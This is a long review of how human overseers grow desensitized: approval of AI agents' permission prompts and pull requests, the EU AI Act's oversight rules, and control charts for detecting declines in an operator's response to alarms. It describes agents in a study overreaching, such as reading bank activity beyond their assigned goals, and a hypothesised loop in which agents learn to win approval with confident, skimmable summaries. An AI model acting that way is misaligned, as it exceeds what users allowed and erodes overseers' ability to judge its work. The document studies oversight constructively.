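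Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Desensitization would produce this drop, but so could tiredness or eagerness to finish, which also grow during a session. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Even if repeated prompts caused the entire drop, they would explain only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it too. Those testers may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or seen no reason to protect a test environment that held none of their own files. People might refuse more often when working on their real projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its own feature.

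People can also approve harmful actions without a long run of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned goals, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. The paper reports that participants explicitly approved most of the overreach. Because five of the 18 actions ran automatically, participants had at most 13 to approve, hardly enough to cause fatigue. Some participants may have read the request about bank activity and found it helpful.

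In other cases, reading the prompt wouldn't have helped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned on a mode that allows every action without asking.

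Those 80 cases suggest that any approval rate is incomplete, because people who have switched the prompts off no longer approve or refuse anything. The most desensitized users may therefore drop out of the data. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Similarly, nurses who permanently silence a monitor no longer appear in its response-time data. An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of actions still produce a prompt.

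### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People who turn off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

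Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. Part of the increase in interruptions could arise because users who don't get prompts can't stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. But this can hardly explain the whole increase. If the only change were that the share of fully automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in those sessions and only 1% in the others to raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. Experienced users probably do intervene more, whichever mode they use.

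It is less clear whether users intervene for safety. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither category shows whether users catch dangerous actions, and interrupting an agent after it has deleted files is too late to prevent the deletion.

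The comparison is also between different users and does not correct for who stays. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the mid-February post had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start, and people who disliked supervising it may have quit early. Following the same users from their first session would distinguish a change in behavior from a change in who remains.

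### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time as they reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone reviews before the project adopts them. Five AI agents had submitted these pull requests to public projects on GitHub during the first seven months of 2025. The researchers selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of them. These people had completed 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 per person.

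Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each reviewer's record, split at its midpoint in time, to 36.8% in the second half. Weighting every reviewer equally gives 30.5% and 36.6%. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 10⁻⁶), but it is small compared with the differences between reviewers. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for 20%.

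Even the late rate is far below the 93% for permission prompts, partly because the two rates count different things. A GitHub review can approve the change, request changes or only comment, and a reviewer can submit several reviews of the same pull request. Someone who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of one in three for that pull request. If they comment only once before approving the next one, their rate for it is one in two. Part of the increase could therefore come from fewer rounds of review.

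Yu and colleagues also divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. This rise of 14.5 percentage points is about twice the 6.7-point rise between the halves of each record, mostly because it compares only the two ends. Approval averaged 29.3% across the first five tenths and 36.7% across the last five, a rise of 7.4 points, which is close to the difference between halves.

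The pooled figure also gives more weight to the most active reviewers, 52 of whom wrote 50 or more reviews each. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) obtained almost identical tenths from just the 173 people with at least 20 reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data. The paired comparison is safer because it compares each person with their own earlier record and includes all 400 people.

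### Slower reviews with fewer comments

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This does not rule out reflexive approval, because the interval includes both waiting and reading. If an agent submits a change at 6 p.m. and the reviewer opens it at 9 the next morning, ten minutes of reading gives a latency of 15 hours and 10 minutes. Two minutes of skimming gives 15 hours and 2 minutes, so a fivefold drop in reading time would not be noticeable in the latency.

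Yu and colleagues suggest that the pull requests spent longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. The longer wait is plausible, since a growing backlog would cause it, though agents may also have begun submitting work at less convenient hours. The claim about reading time has no direct support, because nobody measured it. Measuring it would require recording when the reviewer opens the change, when they decide, and ideally whether they were looking at it in between.

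The evidence that reviewers put in less effort comes from their comments on particular lines of code. These fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and a paired comparison of early and late reviews also found a significant drop. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed about the same wrote slightly more than before. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly, so habituation better explains the drop in comments.

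This argument isn't very convincing, because the number of comments depends on both how hard reviewers looked and how much there was to find. If pull requests had improved, reviewers who still read every line would also approve more often and comment less, so the pattern fits either less careful reviewing or better pull requests. It is some evidence against a third possibility, that reviewers found just as many faults as before but had begun to disregard minor ones when deciding whether to approve.

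The follow-up study examined 10,104 of these comments for signs of declining effort, such as a poorer vocabulary or fewer references to specific code, and found no steady decline in any of its four measures. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the average length barely changed, from 17.6 words in the first tenth to 17.5 in the last. This is evidence against a general decline in care, although reviewers who skim may still write a normal comment when they notice something.

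The follow-up did find that each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than two random halves of the same comments differed from each other. It measured this with sentence embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings lie close together. Yu, Liu and Zhang propose using the distance between early and late comments to monitor habituation. But comments on the same pull request tend to be about the same thing and to fall in the same half of the record, while shuffling spreads them across both halves. A fully attentive reviewer whose project moved from one feature to another would therefore show a similar shift.

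### Did the reviewers change, or the agents?

All the main agents received updates during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more of their work because the work had improved. Yu and colleagues ran several checks on this and related explanations.

The typical size of a pull request did not fall, so agents were not just submitting smaller changes. Size is a poor guide to quality, though, because a better agent could write the same number of lines with fewer mistakes.

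The researchers also estimated the effects of experience and date separately for each of 343 reviewers. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them, while the date seemed to have little effect. In principle, this is evidence against the explanation that approval rose because the agents improved, since an update reaches new and experienced reviewers on the same day. But each reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and ten or twenty reviews are very few for separating their effects.

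Comparing agents' code with human-written code is more informative. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of reviews of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of reviews of human ones in the same projects. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and the agent rate was about ten points higher. Reviewers had evidently not become more lenient in general. The change could equally reflect a growing habit of approving agents' work with little scrutiny or improvements in the agents, which would not affect human-written code.

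Results for individual agents also leave it unclear whether the agents improved or the reviewers changed. Approval rose by 9.1 points for GitHub Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor. Only Copilot's rise is clearly distinguishable from zero, which could be because Copilot improved the most or because it had by far the most reviewers. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, the shifts for Copilot, Devin and Codex were all around nine points. That looks more like a change in the reviewers, but it is based on 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and hardly any reviewer had enough reviews of two agents for a direct comparison.

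The data show that reviewers became somewhat more approving of agents' code, but not why, and both papers acknowledge that better code could be the reason. Counting the defects found after approval would help to settle this, since reviewers who had stopped looking should let a larger share of the faults through. A typical reviewer also wrote only 17 reviews in up to seven months, which seems too few for strong habituation, though many reviewers presumably reviewed other code and used agents themselves.

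### What the law asks of overseers, and three proposed warning signs

The European Union's AI Act relies on human overseers to catch mistakes by AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to stop it while it is running. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

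Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as screening job applicants, so many coding agents fall outside the category. Article 14 also sets no minimum reading time or maximum approval rate. An overseer who has a stop button, understands the system and has heard of automation bias might still approve every request without reading it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that organizations should measure how well oversight works instead of assuming that a human in the loop provides effective oversight. They propose tracking three signs in an overseer's behavior.

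| Sign | What should cause concern | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based | Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or do not get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex | The reviewer has learned to read this kind of work faster |
| Override | The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time, or as the work becomes more complex | The agent has improved |
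| Evidence-seeking | The reviewer does not ask for more information when the stakes rise | The request already contains what the reviewer needs |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reports no tests of these signs. The first two adapt earlier research, and the third is the paper's own proposal. For the override sign, Mitchell and colleagues cite Ancker and colleagues' study of New York clinicians, but that study found little evidence of a decline over time.

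The rise in approvals on GitHub is an example of the override sign, but that sign alone can't show whether the reviewers or the agents changed. The time-based sign requires reading times, which the GitHub data lacks. It would also flag people who approve an uninformative prompt quickly because there is nothing more to read.

Evidence-seeking may be the most promising of the three because it compares the same reviewer's behavior at low and high stakes. Most of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they checked risky requests more closely. If so, logs should show them opening more files or asking more questions before a deletion than before a harmless command, and that difference should shrink as they become desensitized. If the agent became more reliable in general, reviewers would have less reason to check anything, but the difference should not disappear entirely. Someone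 would still have to decide which requests count as high-stakes, and a reviewer who knows the project well may be able to judge the risk of deleting a file without opening it.

Approval rates can also mislead if developers use them to train or evaluate agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training on those approvals leads agents to produce more such summaries. The approval rate would rise even though the work was no better and the reviewers were no more tired than before. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

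They also warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that short reading times count against them can leave a request open while they do something else, and those who must show that they looked for evidence can open files without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output as a more direct check.

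## Detecting a gradual decline in one operator

An operator's acknowledgment rate can slip from 90% to 84% in a few weeks without any single week looking unusual. Manufacturers have long had the same problem with machines that slowly drift, and they use control charts to detect it. A control chart plots a measurement over time and signals when it has moved too far from a baseline. A supervisor could follow a person in the same way:

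1. Choose alarms that are comparable from week to week.
2. Set a baseline from the operator's own earlier record.
3. Adjust for the hour of the shift and the type of alarm.
4. Choose a chart.
5. Set the limit at which the chart signals.
6. Decide in advance what a signal triggers.

Errors in the first three steps look like a change in the operator, and a better chart can't correct them.

### Comparable alarms and a personal baseline

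The best alarms to chart are frequent, similar in urgency, and active until someone acknowledges them. Alarms that stop by themselves leave censored response times, and a change in how many do so can shift the acknowledgment rate. Mixing types of alarm is also risky. *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* describes a year of logs from 99 infusion devices, containing 114,793 alarms. Nurses took an average of 1.81 minutes to respond to air in the line and 2.51 minutes to respond to a completed infusion. A nurse who began to get mostly completion alarms instead of air alarms could appear almost 40% slower even if their response times to each type stayed the same.

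Each operator should be compared with their own past because operators differ in their patients, shifts and habits. Someone who has always acknowledged 82% of alarms may have a harder assignment. Comparing operators with the unit's average can also miss a drop from 96% to 90%, since 90% may still be above that average. A personal baseline removes these stable differences, but not the effect of a new assignment.

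The baseline should come from a fixed period that ends before monitoring begins. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used this approach to monitor the rate of newborns in poor condition. They calculated baseline rates from 2001 to 2004 data, used them to monitor deliveries in 2005, and charted first-time mothers separately from other mothers.

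A baseline that starts after the decline has begun will hide some or all of it. Suppose an operator's weekly acknowledgment rates are 90, 87, 87, 86, 85 and 84%, and the supervisor uses the average of these six weeks, 86.5%, as the baseline. If the operator then stays at 84%, the decline appears to be 2.5 points instead of 6. If the supervisor starts the baseline in the sixth week, no decline appears at all. A rolling baseline, such as the average of the last three months, has a similar flaw because it falls along with the operator's rate.

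An operator's first weeks on the job are an imperfect baseline too, because response may fall while a new operator gets to know the alarms. A personal chart also doesn't show whether the starting level was safe, since an operator who was already ignoring most alarms can have a steady chart.

### Adjusting for the shift and the type of alarm

In the Iranian intensive care unit that Yousefinya and colleagues observed, 59.5% of alarms came during the morning shift, when procedures, doctors' rounds and visitors also added to the nurses' work. A nurse who moves from nights to mornings therefore has more alarms to answer, along with this other work.

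A roster change can shift the acknowledgment rate, just as it can lengthen response times. Suppose an operator acknowledges 93% of alarms in the first half of a shift and 87% in the second, with equal numbers of alarms in each. The overall rate is 90%. If a roster change means that three quarters of the alarms come in the second half, the expected rate drops to 88.5%, even though the operator's behavior hasn't changed.

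To adjust for this, the supervisor uses the baseline data to estimate the probability *p* that the operator will acknowledge an alarm of each type, at each stage of the shift, in time. The sum of these probabilities over a week's alarms is the expected number of acknowledgments. The week's score is then

*z* = (expected − observed) / √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*)).

It gives the number of standard deviations by which the operator fell short. The adjustment should leave out the number of alarms the operator has received since the baseline, because the supervisor wants to detect the effect of that exposure.

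### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954, adds up small shortfalls until they amount to something:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), starting from *S*₀ = 0.

The chart signals when *S* reaches a limit *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* each week keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and *k* is usually half the size of the fall that the supervisor wants to detect. Because *S* can't go below zero, an operator's good months can't offset a later decline.

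Take an operator who receives 100 comparable alarms a week and acknowledges 90% of them within a minute at baseline. If the alarms are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, the six weeks of decline look like this:

| Week | Acknowledged within a minute | Standard deviations below baseline | After the allowance | Cumulative sum |
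|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 87% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 87% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 86% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 85% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 84% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The sum crosses the limit in week six. A simple rule that flags any single week more than three standard deviations below the baseline would require a rate under 81%, so it would not have flagged the decline by then.

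The chart also gives a rough date for the change. The sum was last at zero in week one, so the decline probably began in week two. The average rate since then is 85.8%, which is a better estimate of the operator's new level than the latest week alone.

### The moving average and the simple chart

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the most weight to the latest week and progressively less to earlier ones. If *x*ₜ is the week's rate and *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1,

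*E*ₜ = *λx*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*E*ₜ₋₁,

starting from the baseline *μ*. The chart signals a decline when *E*ₜ falls below

*μ* − *Lσ*√((*λ*/(2 − *λ*)) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)²ᵗ)),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the weekly rate and *L* sets how far away the limit is. With *λ* = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, the operator's average falls to 87.7% in week five, just above the limit of 87.2%. In week six it drops to 86.9%, which is below the limit for the first time, so this chart signals in the same week as the CUSUM.

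The usual way to compare charts is by average run length, the average number of observations before a signal. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for charts that detect both falls and rises. With one observation per week, these run lengths are in weeks.

| Size of the lasting change | Simple chart with limits at three standard deviations | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | EWMA (*λ* = 0.2, *L* = 2.938) |
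|---|---|---|---|
| None, so any signal is false | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA perform almost equally well, but the EWMA may be easier to explain to an operator because its values are in percentage points. The simple chart is faster only for a sudden collapse, and a supervisor can run it alongside either of the others. All of these figures assume an abrupt, lasting change. A gradual decline takes longer to detect because it starts out small.

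### False signals across 50 operators

A supervisor who is looking only for declines can use a one-sided chart. According to a table in the SAS manual *XCHART Statement*, a one-sided CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4 gives a false signal every 335 weeks on average, or more than six years, for one operator. For 50 operators, that means about eight false signals a year (50 × 52 / 335).

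Suppose that five of the 50 operators decline by one standard deviation during the year. The chart would probably detect all five, but the other 45 would produce about seven false signals, so only five of the year's 12 signals would be true. Raising the limit to 5 lengthens the average interval between false signals to 931 weeks per operator. That leaves two or three false signals a year, so about two thirds of all signals would be true. The chart would take longer to detect a decline of one standard deviation, 10.4 weeks on average instead of 8.4. This delay seems well worth accepting, since a supervisor who gets mostly false signals may learn to ignore them, just as a nurse learns to ignore a monitor.

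Real charts will probably give more false signals than this. Alarms often come in clusters, and one long absence can leave ten of them unacknowledged, so weekly rates vary more than the formula for independent alarms implies. If the standard deviation of an operator's rate is 4.5 points and the supervisor assumes 3, a limit of 4 gives a false signal about every 42 weeks instead of every 335. Across 50 operators, that is about 60 false signals a year. Calculating the standard deviation from the operator's baseline weeks is therefore safer than using the formula.

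Errors in the baseline have a similar effect. With eight baseline weeks of 100 alarms each, the estimated baseline has about a one-in-four chance of being at least 0.75 points too high. The operator then appears to have declined by at least a quarter of a standard deviation before any real change, and the average interval between false signals drops to 77 weeks or less. Half a year of baseline data reduces that chance to about one in ten.

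Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found that errors in the baseline substantially affected a CUSUM's false signals even with 1,000 baseline observations. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data with Applications in Health Science* (2017) cites a realistic example in which the true interval between false signals differed from the intended one by a factor of about 100. The average interval across operators can also be misleading, because some operators' charts will signal far too often and others hardly ever. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that estimated limits can make early false signals more likely even when the average interval gets longer.

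Gandy and Kvaløy raise the limit to allow for the uncertainty. A computer draws many artificial baselines at random from the real one and calculates how much the limit would have to change for each. The supervisor then uses a limit high enough for, say, 90% of them. In simulations, this delayed the detection of real changes only modestly. The textbook example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* raises *L* from 2.94 to 3.38, but it has 100 baseline observations, which would take almost two years to collect at one per week.

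### How few alarms are too few

The fewer alarms an operator receives, the more the weekly rate varies by chance. The table shows how long the one-sided CUSUM with a limit of 4 takes, on average, to detect a fall from 90% to about 87%.

| Alarms per week | Standard deviation of the weekly rate | Size of a 3-point fall in standard deviations | Average weeks to a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points | 1 | 8.4 |
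| 25 | 6 points | 0.5 | 27 |
| 6 | 12 points | 0.25 | 77 |

With six alarms a week, the chart is very unlikely to detect such a small decline usefully. After 77 weeks, about a fifth of the operators who had not changed would also have triggered a signal. These figures are rough, because an operator with six alarms can score 100% or 83% but nothing in between. The chart could still detect a much larger drop, such as from 90% to 78% (one standard deviation at six alarms a week), in roughly eight weeks.

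Comparing two periods also needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 90% from 87%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, a supervisor needs about 1,770 alarms in each period. Each period would last 18 weeks at 100 alarms a week, or more than five years at six a week. For a fall from 90% to 80%, about 200 alarms per period are enough.

The most important alarms are the rarest. At the rate in the larger Philadelphia study, a nurse might get about three actionable alarms in a 36-hour week. No chart can detect a small decline in the response to those alarms soon enough to be useful.

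Yu and colleagues' data on GitHub reviewers have the same problem. The typical reviewer had only eight or nine reviews in each half of their record. With so few reviews, chance alone would give the difference in approval rate between the halves a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation across all 400 reviewers was 25. The average rise in approvals is convincing because it combines 400 people, but the data can hardly show which individuals changed.

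Yu and colleagues suggest auditing long runs of consecutive approvals by one reviewer. Whether a run is suspicious depends on the reviewer's usual approval rate. A reviewer who approves 37% of requests has less than a 1% chance of approving any given five in a row. Someone who approves 93% of an agent's permission requests has about an 11% chance of approving any given 30 in a row, even if they read every one.

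When alarms are infrequent, updating the chart after each alarm works better than updating it weekly. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives a formula for outcomes that are either good or bad. To detect a rise in missed alarms from 10% to 20%, the chart adds log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for each missed alarm and subtracts 0.12 for each one answered in time, so about six answered alarms cancel one miss. Updating after each alarm avoids the rough approximation for small weekly counts, but it can't make up for a lack of data.

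### What a signal should trigger

It is better to write down the response to a signal before one appears, because a supervisor who decides afterward may explain it away for a favorite and act on it for someone else. A signal shows only that the rate has probably fallen, and desensitization is just one possible cause. A sensible response is to check first whether the monitors, software, patients or roster have changed, then whether the operator has also become slower to arrive or has missed actionable alarms, and then to talk to the operator.

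The choice of limit also depends on what the supervisor does after a signal. If a signal leads to a ten-minute review of the records, eight false signals a year are a minor nuisance. If it leads to compulsory retraining, the limit should be higher, or the supervisor should require separate evidence, such as a known-answer test (a planted case whose correct response is known in advance). Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when overseers of AI agents miss planted errors, their employer could give them a break, rotate them to other work or retrain them.

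After taking action, the supervisor can restart the CUSUM at half its limit instead of at zero, to find out sooner if the action failed. For the two-sided chart with a limit of 5, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this cuts the average time to detect a fall of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35. The interval between false signals shortens only from 465 observations to 430.

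### Has anyone tried this on operators?

There seems to be no published test of these charts on people who answer alarms, so nobody knows how well they would detect desensitization. The formulas are well established, but they guarantee only that the charts will detect a change in a number. A proper test would run the charts for a year without acting on them, give every operator regular known-answer tests, and check whether the operators whose charts signaled had become more likely to miss things.

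The closest use of the charts is in surgery. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, argue that pooling a surgeon's results over time can delay the detection of a decline, and recommend a CUSUM that scores each operation and adjusts for the patient's risk. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* describes charts of operating time and nerve damage for individual surgeons, updated after every procedure. For one surgeon, a classical chart of operating time gave no signal, but a chart of a different design signaled four times, first at the 52nd operation. In *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals*, fertility specialists used a CUSUM to monitor senior physicians, with a limit that gave a 1.7% chance of declaring adequate performance inadequate.

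Other researchers have used control charts to look for fatigue. Maman, Baghdadi and colleagues (2016) combined heart rate with data from motion sensors worn by people doing manufacturing tasks. This was physical work, and it is unclear whether the method would work for someone watching a screen.

Airports provide the best evidence on monitoring individual operators continuously. Their X-ray machines can add an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and record whether the security officer, called a screener, spots it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who spotted more of the projected items were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real ones through. The odds of catching a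 tester rose by nearly 50% for each standard deviation increase in a screener's projected-image score.

Each screener had to see many images before differences in scores reliably reflected performance rather than luck. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 images per screener, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. A typical screener saw 345 in half a year, or about 13 a week. That is enough to compare screeners fairly every six months, but a weekly CUSUM would take most of a year to detect a 3-point fall from a 90% detection rate.

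The airport's scores also rose over the four years, which made it harder to tell good screeners apart. Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. If they had become familiar with the images, a screener's score could rise while their ability to find real weapons stayed the same or declined.

### Surveillance and gaming

Airports already use monitoring data to judge individual screeners, as Mitchell and colleagues feared employers would do with data on people who oversee AI agents. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores. Buser and colleagues advise that a score with consequences for the person should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. In the last half-year of their data, 82% of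 screeners had seen too few images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough to reach 0.9.

Scoring operators also changes what they do. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to aim for it. If the score is the share of alarms acknowledged within a minute, the easiest way to improve it is to press the button sooner. An operator who used to check 90% of alarms promptly might now check only 80% but acknowledge nearly all of them from a desk. The acknowledgment rate would rise to 98%, and a chart that tracks only declines would stay at zero. Operators can also widen a monitor's limits or switch off an alarm, so that the alarms they would have missed are never counted.

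A two-sided chart would at least flag the sudden improvement. If the operator acknowledges alarms faster but reaches the bedside no sooner, they have probably changed how they use the button rather than how they look after patients. Known-answer tests are harder to game because an operator can't pass them just by pressing the button, though people may learn to recognize the planted cases.

Giving operators less reason to game the measure would also help. Yu and colleagues propose showing reviewers their own approval trend next to the defects later found in the code, but they have not tested this. An employer could go further by showing each operator's chart only to that operator and one supervisor, and by keeping it out of performance reviews. This would protect both data quality and the operator's privacy, but only if operators trusted the employer not to change the rule later.

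## Telling desensitization from other causes

A control chart can show that an operator's response to alarms has fallen, but not why. The operator may be busier or more tired, or may be receiving different alarms. The fall may also be justified because the operator has become more skilled, the automation makes fewer mistakes, or the alarms are no longer very reliable. These causes leave different patterns in the data, so a supervisor can often rule some of them out from the log alone. Ruling out the others requires a test with a known right answer.

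### Heavier workload and tiredness

The effects of overload should rise and fall with workload, so a simple check is to compare the operator's responses during quiet hours now with those from several months ago. If they have worsened, workload can't be the whole explanation. If responses have worsened only in busy hours, workload is the likelier cause, but distrust may still contribute, because people in laboratory experiments kept checking unreliable alarms until they became too busy.

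Tiredness should increase with hours on shift and with lack of sleep. One way to check for it is to compare responses in the first hour of shifts that follow days off. Recovery after rest doesn't prove that tiredness was the cause, because habituation also partly fades with rest. An unfamiliar signal is a more informative test, because a tired operator should respond poorly to it, while a habituated one should respond about as well as anyone else.

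In most jobs, time on task, workload and months of exposure are hard to separate. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) separated them in a study at an international airport. European rules limit security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. The researchers randomly assigned some officers to work for up to 60 minutes and the rest to continue as before, and analyzed the 22 in the first group and 19 in the second who completed enough sessions. Over four months, these officers inspected 436,512 images of bags, some of which contained a projected weapon or bomb. The researchers estimated the separate effects of minutes into the session, images per minute, days since the start of the study and time of day.

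In the 60-minute group, the hit rate (the share of projected items that officers spotted) held steady during a session when the workload was low or average, and fell only when it was high. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier airport study in which the hit rate dropped from 94% to 87% over 30 minutes, but only when officers inspected more than 5.4 images a minute.

The officers in the 60-minute group also became slightly faster during a session and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Under pressure, their performance worsened as their response times shortened, so a supervisor who looked only for slowing would have missed the decline. Over the four months, the group's hit rate rose a little and the control group's did not measurably change, so there was no sign of gradual desensitization. Feedback on every projected item may have helped prevent it. Officers could also stop early if they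 felt tired, so long sessions may have a larger effect at airports with fixed schedules.

### A different mix of alarms

Suppose a nurse promptly answers 95% of heart-rate alarms and 70% of oxygen alarms. If 80% of the alarms are about heart rate, the overall rate is 90%. If the ward then admits more patients with lung disease and oxygen alarms become half of the total, the overall rate drops to 82.5%, even though the nurse answers each type at the same rate as before.

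The supervisor checks for this by applying the nurse's current rate for each alarm type to the old mix of alarms. Here the result is 90% again, so the change in mix explains the entire fall. Desensitization would have lowered the rate for at least one type.

Operators may respond less to one alarm because they have become habituated to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments on how habituation to ordinary computer notifications carries over to security warnings, which can happen even when people distinguish between the two. A new device that beeps all day could therefore reduce the response to an older alarm with a similar sound. The log would then show a declining response to the older alarm, even though that alarm had not changed in number, reliability or appearance.

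### Growing skill and better automation

A skilled operator learns which alarms can wait, so response to alarms that need no action should fall while response to actionable ones stays the same or improves. Desensitization should reduce response to both kinds. The nurses in the larger Philadelphia study looked skilled, since they answered actionable alarms much faster than other alarms. Someone other than the operator should judge which alarms were actionable.

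Slower responses can also mean more careful ones. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, asked 51 people to sort alerts about possible attacks on a computer network. For one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and for the other, 96% were. The 50% group was 39% faster but caught only about 90% of the attacks, while the 96% group caught nearly all of them. The 96% group saw so few real attacks that this difference could be luck, but it is still hard to describe the slower group as neglectful.

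Operators can also lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents for a long time may lose the abilities they need to judge the agents' work. Someone who has lost skill may read every request and still not recognize a dangerous one. One way to check is to give the operator an announced test with plenty of time. An operator who fails it probably lacks the skill, while one who passes but misses the same problem in routine work probably isn't looking or doesn't think the problem is worth stopping for.

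Better automation matters most as an alternative explanation when people review a system's work, as they do with AI agents. If a software update caused a rise in approvals, people who begin reviewing after it should approve about as often as experienced reviewers. Independent experts can check more directly by examining a random sample of early and late submissions without knowing the dates or the decisions. Reviewers who are still attentive should catch the same share of faults as before, even though there are fewer faults.

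Better automation can make a reviewer worse at catching faults, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Suppose an agent improves so that faults fall from 10% of its submissions to 1%, while the share of faults the reviewer misses rises from 10% to 30%. Missed faults then fall from 1% of all submissions to 0.3%, so the result is safer overall even though the reviewer's detection is worse.

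### Justified distrust

Justified distrust of an alarm should track its positive predictive value and apply only to that alarm. A response that keeps declining for months while that value stays the same suggests habituation instead.

An operator can judge an alarm's reliability correctly and still respond to it too rarely. If missing a real event is nine times as bad as responding to a false alarm, ignoring an alarm that is true 30% of the time is a mistake, even if the operator knows that most of its activations are false.

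| Cause of the fall | Expected pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Continues while the alarm's reliability is constant; partly recovers with rest | Change how the alarm looks or sounds |
| Justified distrust | Follows the alarm's predictive value | Make the alarm more reliable and see whether response returns |
| Heavier workload | Appears when demands coincide | Compare quiet hours from different months |
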